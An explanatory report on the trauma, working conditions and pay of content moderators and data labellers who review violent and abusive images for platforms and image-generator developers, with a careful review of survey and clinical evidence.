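# Reviewing harmful images: the psychological cost to content moderators and to the people who make image generators safe

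## Who looks at harmful images for a living, and what counts as trauma?

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and the law. Software does much of this work, and companies pay content moderators to do the rest. In an ordinary shift, moderators look at photographs and videos of killings, torture and child abuse, and many report symptoms of trauma. Companies that build image generators, the AI systems that turn written descriptions into pictures, also need people to look at such material, both to show safety filters what to block and to test whether the filters work. A "reviewer" is anyone whose paid work includes looking at this material: moderators, testers, hotline analysts, and the data annotators who label images so that an AI system can learn from them.

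*The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 100,000 commercial moderators worldwide. Meta's *Detecting violations* lists over 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram alone, working in more than 80 languages. Both numbers may soon be out of date. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports cuts at one large platform, and *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) describes a similar move at Meta and a former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential.

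### One image, one decision

Suppose somebody posts a photograph of a man lying dead in a street. Another user reports it, or the platform's software flags it, and it joins a queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has a queue of posts to evaluate one at a time. The moderator opens the photograph and has to work out which rule applies, for example by judging whether it is news from a war or a killer's boast. Depending on that judgment and the platform's rules, the picture stays up, goes behind a warning label or comes down.

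When moderators remove a post, they also mark which policy it broke. Meta uses those labels to improve its detection software, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*. Spence and DeMarco (2025) report in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. Even so, they sometimes have to look closely. Steiger and colleagues quote an account of moderators pausing, rewinding and zooming in to see what is really happening in a video.

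Two kinds of software screen uploads before a moderator sees them. The simpler kind, hash matching, computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, from an image and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal images. If it finds a match, the platform can remove the image without anyone viewing it again. Microsoft's PhotoDNA does this for images of child abuse, and several large platforms share a similar database of extremist material. People who repost such images often alter them to avoid an exact match, so some systems also look for near-duplicates. But these lists don't include new images, such as those a generator has just made.

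Platforms check new images with classifiers, which are models that score how likely an image is to belong to a category such as graphic violence. The platform sets the threshold score at which it acts. Suppose that 1,000 of a million images show graphic violence, and that the classifier flags 3,000 images, 900 of which are violent. Its recall, the share of harmful images it catches, is 90%, and its precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful, is 30%. The 100 violent images it missed reach users, who may report them. The 3,000 flagged images go to moderators, unless the platform trusts the classifier enough to delete them unseen. Lowering the threshold usually catches more violent images but also sends more harmless ones to moderators.

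Meta says its technology works well on repeat violations and obviously graphic material, but finds that people make better decisions in ambiguous cases. Steiger and colleagues pointed out that people also have to label the examples a classifier learns from and keep checking it as policies and offending material change.

### The images at issue

The material falls into three broad groups. The first is graphic violence, including beheadings and animal cruelty, which *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples of what moderators assess. The second is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video of the sexual abuse of children. It is called AI-generated CSAM when it is produced or altered with a generative model. The third is sexual images made or shared without the consent of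 the person shown, such as an ex-partner's private photographs or the output of a "nudifying" app that strips the clothes from an ordinary picture. If the person in that picture is a child, the result is CSAM.

Moderators' exposure to harmful material varies a great deal by employer. For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 contractors, recruiting in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About two thirds reviewed material showing physical or sexual child abuse, and the average contractor spent three hours a day on potentially distressing content. At the entertainment-industry moderation company that Spence and DeMarco studied, about a third of moderators had seen child sexual abuse material, while more than three quarters had seen hate speech.

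### What the diagnoses mean

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has a strict definition. American psychiatrists take it from the DSM-5, the manual of mental disorders that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013; SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014), a US health agency's reprint, gives it in full. After a qualifying exposure, the person must have:

- at least one intrusion symptom, such as nightmares or intrusive memories (unwanted thoughts or images of the event that return without being called up)
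- persistent avoidance of reminders
- at least two negative changes in thinking or mood
- at least two changes in arousal, such as poor sleep or a strong startle reaction

The symptoms must last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment. They must not come from a drug or another medical condition.

Criterion A requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence in at least one of four ways: living through the event, witnessing it in person, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, or, under Criterion A4, "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of it. The manual's examples for A4 are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who are repeatedly exposed to details of child abuse. A note excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures "unless this exposure is work related".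 Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024), a summary of the manual's later text revision, has the same rule.

Whether an image counts under Criterion A depends on why the viewer was looking at it. A moderator who watches beheadings for work can meet the criterion, but a teenager who comes across one while scrolling does not, even after two months of being unable to sleep. Hate speech does not qualify by itself, however exhausting it is, and the manual does not specify how many exposures count as "repeated".

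The wording also predates image generators and fits them awkwardly. A tester who prompts a model until it draws a convincing murder has seen no actual event, so a clinician has to judge whether seeing the image meets the criterion. Some generated images do show real victims, though. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how offenders train models further on existing CSAM to produce new abuse images of particular children.

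Secondary traumatic stress is a looser term for trauma-like symptoms from exposure to the suffering of others. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals* (Henderson, Jewell and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an index of stress that typically falls short of the full criteria for PTSD. The paper separates it from vicarious trauma, a slower shift towards suspicion and cynicism, and from burnout, which comes from pressures such as workload and short staffing. Other writers use the terms less carefully; Steiger and colleagues, for instance, call vicarious trauma a form of PTSD. Most of this vocabulary developed around therapists, who, unlike moderators, work with patients.

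Depression does not require a traumatic event. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025) lists its symptoms, which include sadness, exhaustion, guilt, loss of interest, poor concentration and disturbed sleep or appetite. General distress is broader. Spence and DeMarco measured it with the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about the past week that covers anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. A high total alone shows that a person is struggling, but not which of these problems they have.

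### A score is not a diagnosis

Most studies of moderators use questionnaires and report the share of people who score above a cut-off. A questionnaire used this way is a kind of classifier, so the arithmetic of recall and precision applies to it. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools* (Levis, Yan and colleagues, 2019) does this arithmetic for the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire with a usual cut-off of 10 points out of 27. At that cut-off, it identifies 78% of people who have depression and correctly clears 87% of those who do not.

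If 1,000 people take the questionnaire and 100 of them are depressed, it flags 78 of the 100 and 13% of the other 900, which is 117 people. A researcher who treats the score as a diagnosis would count all 195 and report a rate of about 20% when the true rate is 10%. Most of the people flagged would not have the disorder. The rarer the condition, the larger the overestimate is relative to the true rate. At a true rate of 5%, the questionnaire flags 16%.

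Published depression rates show a gap in the same direction. Levis and colleagues examined 69 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and found an average depression rate of 31% when the pooled studies used questionnaires and 17% when they used diagnostic interviews. Those averages come from different populations, which could explain part of the difference. But in the twelve meta-analyses that reported both a questionnaire rate and a rate from interviews or mixed methods, the questionnaire rate was always higher, by an average of ten percentage points.

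Questionnaires can also suggest more PTSD among moderators than clinical interviews find. Gauthier and colleagues gave 19 moderators in the Seattle area both. Five scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in one. False positives may not explain the whole gap, since the questionnaire covers trauma from any part of a person's life, while the interviewers asked specifically about moderation. Studies in this field often confuse these sources of trauma. *Validity, Reliability, and Factor Structure of the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale-French Version* (2019) cites evidence that standard PTSD questionnaires can pick up events in respondents' own lives when researchers mean to measure the effect of other people's suffering.

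The Military Health System's *Assessment for PTSD* (2024), which guides American military clinicians, rules out using any screening measure or cut-off as the sole basis for a diagnosis and suggests a structured interview to confirm one. A high score can still be meaningful without a diagnosis, because the person may have real symptoms, such as nightmares.

### Where people see harmful images in an image generator

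Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of pictures and captions, often scraped from the internet with little cleaning. In a common design, called a diffusion model, software adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a user's words and remove the noise step by step until a picture appears.

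The developer may then run the model as a service, where filters can check each request and picture, or release the model's weights (the numbers set during training) for anyone to download. The developer doesn't see what people make with downloaded weights on their own computers.

Investigators have found CSAM in datasets behind popular models, so developers try to remove harmful images before training. That does not settle the matter, because a generator can combine things that it never saw together. Kale and colleagues trained small models on blond people without glasses and on people with glasses who were not blond, and the models could then produce blond people in glasses. A generator that has seen adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children poses the same problem, which is one reason why the checking goes on after training. People may meet harmful images at five points:

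1. Labelling examples for a training-data filter. The filter's classifier learns from images that data annotators have sorted.
2. Red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce what it should refuse.
3. Rating outputs. Annotators score generated pictures for quality or safety, and a rater who expects harmless pictures may still get a harmful one.
4. Checking flagged outputs. When an output filter flags a request or a picture on a running service, a person may look to see whether the filter was right.
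5. Handling reports. A user complains about a picture and someone opens it. If it is CSAM, a hotline analyst may have to look at it as well.

Red-teaming resembles moderation least. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes red-teamers using their own mischief and creativity to get round a model's safeguards, documenting the output and how harmful it could be, and then repeating the process. They have to think of a harmful image themselves, rather than wait for whatever arrives, and they see it if they succeed in generating it.

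### Who may lawfully handle CSAM

The law limits some of this looking. Kale and colleagues call CSAM the only media that is illegal to create, possess or distribute in the United States, and most other countries ban it too. Their summary of who may do what takes a mainly American view:

| | View or hold CSAM | Use hashes of it | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
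| AI developers and providers | Only in narrow cases | Yes | Only in narrow cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies can work with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only in narrow cases. A company may sometimes extract embeddings (numerical summaries of images) from CSAM that it detects on its own platform to train a detector. For direct access, it would need to partner with the police or with a hotline such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access for building detection tools, but they cannot test whether a generator will produce CSAM. The police can run such tests but may lack the money or expertise.

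Developers cannot lawfully test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by prompting it to do so. They report testing stand-in concepts instead or avoiding such tests altogether. Both approaches keep their staff from being exposed to CSAM but leave developers less sure of what the model can do.

The prohibition protects moderators much less, because nobody knows what an unfamiliar upload contains until a person or a program has examined it. Gauthier and colleagues interviewed 19 American moderators, 17 of whom reviewed content showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. The United States has no comparable ban on possessing images of graphic violence, so a developer that wants a better violence filter can collect such images and pay people to label them.

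## How is the work organised, outsourced and paid?

The people who label violent images for an AI developer, or take down posts for a social media platform, often work for an outsourcing vendor, which recruits, pays and supervises them under a contract with the technology company. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London (TBIJ, 2025) spoke to about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries over two and a half years. It reports that technology companies employ some moderators directly but that vendors employ many more. The big vendors include Teleperformance, a French company now called TP, and the Canadian company Telus Digital. Sama, a smaller firm with headquarters in San Francisco and offices in Nairobi, has held contracts with both Facebook and OpenAI.

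### Who decides what

The technology company writes the moderation rules, usually through its trust-and-safety department, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust-and-safety staff, most of them managers or directors. As the volume of harmful material grew, companies responded with larger teams, outsourcing and automation. The rules then had to be broad enough to cover many cases and specific enough for a large workforce, or a program, to apply. They also change whenever users invent a new slur or kind of abuse, so reviewers must keep relearning them.

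Vendors apply those rules by timing and scoring moderators' work. In News Sniffer's *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, a former Sama moderator describes "action handling time", the time allowed for analysing and rating a piece of content, and says the company measured success in seconds. Another measure, the utilisation rate, is the share of a shift that a moderator spends active in the system. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, a study of African moderators by Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), a TikTok moderator called Bogale says he might have 20 reported videos to review in an hour. If he finished early, he had to open an empty queue and refresh it to keep his rate up, because managers sent letters to people whose rate dropped too low.

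Moderators' accuracy is measured by how often the person or system checking their decisions agrees with them. In Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union*, a moderator describes losing bonuses for scoring below 94%. Disagreement over seven decisions in a hundred would be enough to cause that. The same moderator said that people could take wellness breaks, but would then miss their accuracy targets.

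In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), workers in Nairobi say that their scores for tasks per hour, accuracy and idle time influenced their shifts and whether the vendor renewed their contracts, as well as their bonuses. Some spent months "on the bench", unpaid but required to stay on call.

Ambiguous images make it harder for moderators to score well. Deciding whether a picture is news or a boast takes time, and the moderator may still disagree with the checker. Aman, a moderator from Tigray in Ethiopia, had to review large amounts of ambiguous material about the war in his own region. He told AlgorithmWatch that such material lowered reviewers' accuracy and lost them bonuses. AlgorithmWatch gathered these accounts through a confidential survey and direct outreach to workers. They are good evidence of how the scoring can operate, but they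 don't establish how common each practice is.

The vendor usually provides the counselling too. Tanisha, another moderator in the African study, calculated how many people the therapists at her site could see. The site had more than 200 people on shift and at most two therapists, each with seven working hours after a break. Together they could see 42 people a day in 20-minute sessions, about a fifth of the shift, or 28 in half-hour sessions, which she said also happened. Getting an appointment can also depend on a manager. TBIJ's *Behind TikTok’s boom* (2022) describes a TikTok moderator at Teleperformance in Colombia who needed a supervisor's approval for support and then waited two months for a response.

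A lack of confidentiality gave moderators in the African study another reason to avoid counselling. All 15 interviewees raised the problem, and some said that their private conversations had reached their managers. Interviewees also said that managers ignored counsellors' recommendations. Counsellors employed by the vendor can't lower a quota when moderators tell them it is too high.

Secrecy agreements with platforms or vendors prevent moderators from discussing the details of their work, according to BusinessWorld. Abdelkadir and colleagues report that moderators may not disclose which platform they work for, where the office is or what kinds of material they review. A data labeller told the news agency AFP (2025) that a former employer owed her around $900, but she could not name the company because of such an agreement. Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since posts contain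 private information and publishing detailed moderation rules would help people evade them, but these reasons don't justify preventing a worker from naming an employer that owes her money.

### The Sama contracts in numbers

Payments under a set of contracts between OpenAI and Sama are unusually well documented. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated the contracts for TIME magazine, using payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages to label, many of which described sexual abuse, violence or hate speech. The labels helped to train a detector that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT.

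OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour. The workers, around three dozen people in three teams, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Junior labellers received a basic salary of $170 a month, plus commission for speed and accuracy. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, which made up almost 30% of their pay before commission. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

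OpenAI would have paid $112.50 for a nine-hour shift if Sama billed for every hour. A junior labeller on $1.32 an hour would have taken home $11.88 for the same shift. Sama said its $12.50 hourly rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and the worker's figure is after tax, so the difference is not all profit. Take-home pay comes to between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid at the rates Perrigo found, and 30% at the highest rate Sama quoted.

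The parties disagreed about most of the rest:

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama managed pay |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | OpenAI had understood that one-to-one counselling was available |

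The accounts differ most on the number of passages. A worker who took no breaks would have just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, about three and a half minutes at 150, and nearly eight at 70. Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and a person reading 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read 1,000 words before deciding on a label. The workers' numbers are possible only if most passages were short or people skimmed the long ones.

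Over a five-day week, a worker would read 350 passages by Sama's figure, or 750 to 1,250 by the workers' figures. The evidence for these counts is thinner than the evidence for pay, which includes payslips. Sama's figure comes from a company spokesperson, and the higher figures come from three employees.

A client that pays by the hour benefits from faster work, even if the contract sets no quota. Each labelled passage would have cost OpenAI about $1.61 at 70 passages a shift and 45 cents at 250. The worker's take-home pay per passage, at $1.32 an hour, would have fallen from 17 cents to 5. Commission could offset only a little of that drop, since a junior labeller who exceeded every target still took home no more than $1.44 an hour.

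All four workers said that pressure to be productive made counselling sessions rare. One said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama called it "incorrect" that workers had access only to group sessions. Both accounts could be true in part, because workers can have the right to see a therapist at any time but also have targets that make it hard to go. OpenAI said it had also understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. It described this as its "previous understanding", which suggests that it had relied on what Sama told it.

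Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot collecting harmful images for the company. Sama said it stopped because OpenAI had asked for illegal categories of image, while OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication. Workers said managers told them the work was cancelled because TIME had just published an investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 premium, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that they relied on the work to provide for their families.

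### Why companies outsource, and who is responsible

The most obvious reason to outsource moderation is cheap labour. In *Where Have Barcelona's Facebook Moderators Gone?*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) describes companies such as Meta using wage differences between places to cut costs, with Barcelona between Silicon Valley and poorer countries. Language and time zones matter as well. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that Africa has English speakers, working hours that suit American and European business, and a young, educated workforce with few other job options.

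Outsourcing also makes a workforce easier to move or shrink. In April 2025 Telus told its staff in Barcelona that a client was leaving but did not name it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2000 jobs in Barcelona*. The unions identified the client as Meta, which said it had moved the work elsewhere and was not reducing its review efforts. Telus then laid off 2,062 people and, as their employer, negotiated the terms with the unions.

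When work is outsourced, the client and the contractor can each say that the other is responsible for how workers are treated. OpenAI said that Sama managed pay and mental health support. Facebook said that it required its vendors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". According to AFP, OpenAI says it takes action against suppliers that break its contracts. Contract terms could protect workers, but only if the client finds out about breaches, and a worker under a secrecy agreement may have no safe way to report one.

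Client visits do not necessarily help moderators. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a project manager would follow the client's representative even to the toilet so that nobody could speak to him alone. Interviewees also said vendors chose quiet employees to meet visitors. Better inspections alone may not solve the problem, because Badru, a current moderator, said he had raised concerns directly with client representatives and nothing had changed.

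Outsiders have even less information. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's (2025) entry on reported abuses in Ghana lists Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as clients, but gives the employer as "not reported". A Catalan court paused its ruling on the Barcelona dismissals while it sought the agreement between Meta and the subcontractor, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026).

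These conditions can exist even when the people who run trust and safety care about users. In Shulruff and Menking's interviews, the most common motive by a wide margin was a wish to protect users. Many interviewees also enjoyed the difficulty of the problems and admired their colleagues. They complained that other departments saw them as a cost or as people who blocked new products, and that they had heavy responsibility but little power to act on it. One said that people in the job "don't unplug" from it.

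A department that its company regards as a cost is presumably in a weak position to argue for paying vendors more. The interviews are also limited evidence about the work in general. About three quarters of the participants lived in North America, and all but two still worked in technology, so people who had burned out and left the industry are mostly missing. Thirteen had once been content moderators, but only three mentioned a past role at a vendor. A moderator in Nairobi may share a manager's wish to protect people, but has much less freedom to change teams, take a break or leave.

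### Where the work is done now

Kenya became a centre for moderation in 2019, when Facebook hired Sama to review posts from sub-Saharan Africa and Sama brought moderators to Nairobi from across the region. TikTok began moderating content there in 2023. Meta has since moved its operation from Kenya to Ghana, and other vendors run sites in Tunisia.

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. Many said job advertisements had mentioned "customer service" or "translation". Nedum, who moderated TikTok, learned what the job involved on the first day of training, after signing the contract. People who had moved countries for the job could rarely afford to go back by the time they found out. The training gave some moderators little warning, because the example videos were much milder than the ones they later had to review.

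Work permits tied moderators to the job. Vendors brought them in on permits much shorter than their contracts, and the longer permits often did not arrive. Badru said police who stopped him would ask for money if he could not show valid papers. Moderators were entitled to a trip home each year at the vendor's expense, but without a valid permit they could not safely take it. Others described low pay despite earlier promises, and contracts that ended with two days' notice.

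The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, many of whose members have union ties, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the sample. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, secrecy agreements may have kept some of the worst-treated people away, and the researchers avoided current Meta moderators for fear of exposing them to retaliation. They also found the same problems across several vendors and both platforms, so a single bad employer is unlikely to be the explanation. The study does not establish how much of the moderators' distress comes from these conditions.

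Governments have economic reasons to tolerate such conditions. Kenya treats outsourcing as central to economic growth, and in 2024 its president announced plans to attract more of it and create a million jobs over five years. A government that strictly enforces labour standards may lose the vendor to another country, as the move from Kenya to Ghana showed.

Elsewhere, vendors have chosen sites for their languages as well as their wages. Sama employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India. Gauthier and colleagues recruited moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, as well as the United States. In Colombia, TikTok moderators were earning about $10 a day in 2022, close to the $12 that a junior Sama labeller took home. In Turkey, TBIJ (2025) found that Telus moderators working on TikTok earned close to the minimum wage.

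The Telus site in Barcelona covered Catalan, Dutch, French, Hebrew, Portuguese and Spanish. Landauro, Mukherjee and Faus (2025) mention that it had worked with other centres in Bulgaria, Colombia and Portugal. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the people laid off in Barcelona had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin.

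La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026) describes moderators in Barcelona who still work for TikTok through Majorel, a vendor that TP has owned since 2023. But Europe's share of the work seems to be shrinking. Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) reports hundreds of job losses in Ireland and Spain as TikTok and Meta turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

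### The same workers now label data for AI

Moderating a post and labelling an example for an AI system can look identical to the worker, who in both cases examines a picture or a passage and chooses a category. A single decision can also both remove a post and help train a model.

Vendors have sold content moderation and data labelling side by side for years. Sama moderated Facebook and labelled text for OpenAI during the same period. In January 2023 it announced that it would leave moderation and text work to focus on labelling images and video for computer vision, AI that interprets pictures. The Fairwork Project, which assesses working conditions, found unpaid overtime, short contracts and excessive surveillance at Sama, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025). It also acknowledged that Sama's managers had engaged with the findings and promised improvements.

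Workers also move between moderation and data labelling. According to an account of Kenyan data labelling in Digital Humanities Now (2026), many people do both or switch between them. When a reporter for 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* visited Kenya in early 2026, nearly everyone he spoke to had been a labeller or moderator, or knew one. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI company. These are impressions rather than a count, but researchers and campaigners increasingly study the two groups together. Equidem, a labour-rights organisation, interviewed 113 moderators and labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines for a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) summarises.

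Labellers can have even less security than moderators. Many work as freelancers or on short contracts, without an employee's protections. Kenya's Data Labelers Association told AFP that the labelling platform Remotasks suddenly cut off workers' accounts in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Remotasks' parent company replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed work. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, argued in an interview with the AI Now Institute that companies justify poor conditions by treating the work as entry-level or temporary, although people in Kenya have been doing it for more than a decade.

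Labellers often don't know what their labels are for, because the work reaches them through a platform, a subcontractor or both. Moderators in Barcelona seem to have been in a similar position. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reported in November that they had spent years looking at the worst material on social media, and that nobody had told them their work was being used to train AI. According to El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026), they had been assured that they were tracking fake news.

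Meta explains on its website that moderators' decisions also train machines, but that is a poor substitute for telling people when they take the job. Someone who knew this might have asked for more money or asked how long the job would last. Not telling workers also makes it hard to count the people who look at harmful images to make image generators safe, since some of them may not know that this is what their work is for.

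## How many moderators are harmed, and how strong is the evidence?

Estimates of how many content moderators have PTSD range from about one in twenty to four in five. The lowest comes from a study of 19 moderators in the Seattle area, more than half of whom earned at least $90,000 a year. The highest comes from 144 people in Nairobi who were suing Facebook's owner. Several surveys found rates in between. None of these groups is a representative sample of the world's moderators, and each estimate depends heavily on whom the researchers reached and what they counted as harm.

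### What the harm is like

For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence and Bifulco (2023) interviewed 11 moderators who had reviewed CSAM. The six women and five men came from eight countries and worked full-time, either for commercial companies or for hotlines that handle CSAM. The researchers found them through social media, existing contacts and introductions from earlier interviewees. Each interview lasted about an hour.

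The moderators interviewed said that sex with a partner or the presence of a child could bring on thoughts of the abuse they had seen. Some had to stop or distract themselves during sex, and a couple had begun to avoid children. One took two or three days off because they could not stop thinking about the material. Many learned to shut down emotionally within a few months, which made the job possible but left a couple of them wondering whether something was wrong with them.

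These experiences resemble the intrusion, avoidance and mood symptoms in the definition of PTSD, although the interviewers did not diagnose anyone. Some moderators said at first that the job had not affected them, but when questioned further they always gave an example of a past or present difficulty. Spence and Bifulco suggest that people are reluctant to complain about a job they agreed to do, or fail to notice gradual changes. That is plausible, but someone who volunteers for a study of psychological effects and is repeatedly asked about them will probably think of one. The interviews are good evidence of what the harm is like, but eleven volunteers can't show how common it is.

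### Three surveys of distress

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and three co-authors, 2024) was one of the first large attempts to count how many moderators are harmed. Of the 213 moderators who started its anonymous online survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 distress questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 40. Of those, 53.0% scored above 11, the level that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, and 47.6% scored at least 13, which is typical of clinical depression. Only 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range, so the share counted as distressed depends on the cutoff.

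The researchers advertised the survey on social media and asked moderators to pass it on, so nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't respond. Spence and DeMarco later acknowledged that traumatised moderators may have been keener to respond, and that some respondents may never have been moderators. To protect anonymity, the survey didn't ask about employers, so it can't separate outsourced moderators from direct employees.

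Spence and DeMarco tried to fix the sampling problem by repeating the survey inside one company, which moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of its about 200 moderators, 160 answered. Of those, 24.4% were in the moderate-to-severe range and 33.75% scored at least 13. Both rates were lower than in the online survey, as one would expect if distressed people had been overrepresented there. But these moderators were younger, more often male and mostly in Asia, and had done the job for an average of 21 months rather than 52. Any of those differences could have lowered the rates.

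The 80% response rate limits how much the missing people could change the result. About 39 of the 160 who responded were in the moderate-to-severe range. If all 40 who did not respond were well, the rate for the whole company would be just under 20%, and if all 40 were badly distressed, it would be just under 40%. If people answered honestly, the company's true rate is between those two figures.

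There are some reasons to be cautious about the survey's findings. The company's own trust-and-safety staff sent out the link, so employees might have answered carefully even though the survey was anonymous. The company also approved the final manuscript and does not want the data shared, so other researchers can't check the analysis. An employer that allows psychologists to study its moderators is probably also more confident than most that the results will be good. This one had a wellbeing service designed for its moderators, and only 29% of them saw distressing material daily. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support to moderation, half said their wellbeing had improved.

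Published figures for a normal score also differ widely. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 for the general population, which makes their moderators' average of 10.7 look alarming. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9 on the same questionnaire, which would put those moderators only slightly above normal. Because the comparison depends so much on the choice of benchmark, it is weak evidence by itself.

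The African moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed averaged 21.9, far above either benchmark. More than half (55%) were in the moderate-to-severe or severe range, and fewer than 7% were in the low or healthy range. Over a quarter said they were still using drugs or medication to deal with their mental health.

The 55% understates the contrast with the entertainment company because the two papers group scores differently. Spence and DeMarco count everyone above "mild" as moderate-to-severe, while Abdelkadir and colleagues have a separate "moderate" group, which their 55% leaves out. Among current TikTok moderators, they report that 32% were in the moderate group and another 32% scored higher, so the figure to compare with the company's 24.4% is about 64%.

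Recruitment through moderators' own online groups probably raised that figure, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Two thirds of the African moderators saw distressing material several times a day, and many had the problems with pay, permits and counselling that come with outsourced work there. The two groups were not doing the same job under the same conditions, although which of these factors causes the harm is a separate question.

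### Why the same 43 people are both 26% and 48%

Gauthier and colleagues used more specific questionnaires. They invited moderators by emailing contractors affiliated with a major technology company, paid each participant $50 and removed 15 people who failed at least two attention checks. Of the remaining 166, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression. More than two thirds (68.7%) reported at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach problems, and 18.3% scored in the questionnaire's hazardous range for drinking. The 166 participants had an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

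The paper also gives the PTSD rate as 47.8%, which describes the same 43 people as the 25.9% figure. Because PTSD requires a traumatic event, the questionnaire first asks whether the person has ever had one, and 90 of the 166 said yes. The 43 people are 47.8% of those 90 and 25.9% of the whole sample. In one place the paper mistakenly says that about half "the sample" probably had PTSD, when it was about half of those who reported a trauma. For the share of moderators affected, 25.9% is the right figure.

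All 166 respondents reviewed distressing material for a living, yet 76 of them reported no qualifying trauma. Some had probably seen nothing bad enough to qualify. Others may have thought the question was about events like a car crash or an assault, and not about their job. Anyone who misread it that way was counted as free of PTSD whatever their symptoms, which would make 25.9% too low. Some of the 43 people counted in the 25.9% may have been describing the effects of such an event instead of their work, which would make the figure too high as a measure of what moderation does to people. The questionnaire alone can't show which error is larger.

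### What clinical interviews found in Seattle

For a second study, Gauthier and colleagues recruited 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers, all in the greater Seattle area. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and hours. Everyone completed the questionnaires and then had a structured interview with a trained clinical interviewer. Licensed psychologists reviewed the results every week. This is the only study here that has both a comparison group and clinical interviews:

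| | 19 moderators | 26 labellers and support workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 (26.3%) | 4 (15.4%) |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 (42.1%) | 8 (30.8%) |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 (15.8%) | 0 |
| Major depression at some time in life, by interview | 11 (57.9%) | 7 (26.9%) |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, by questionnaire | 17 (89.5%) | 13 (50.0%) |
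| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 (10.5%) | 10 (38.5%) |

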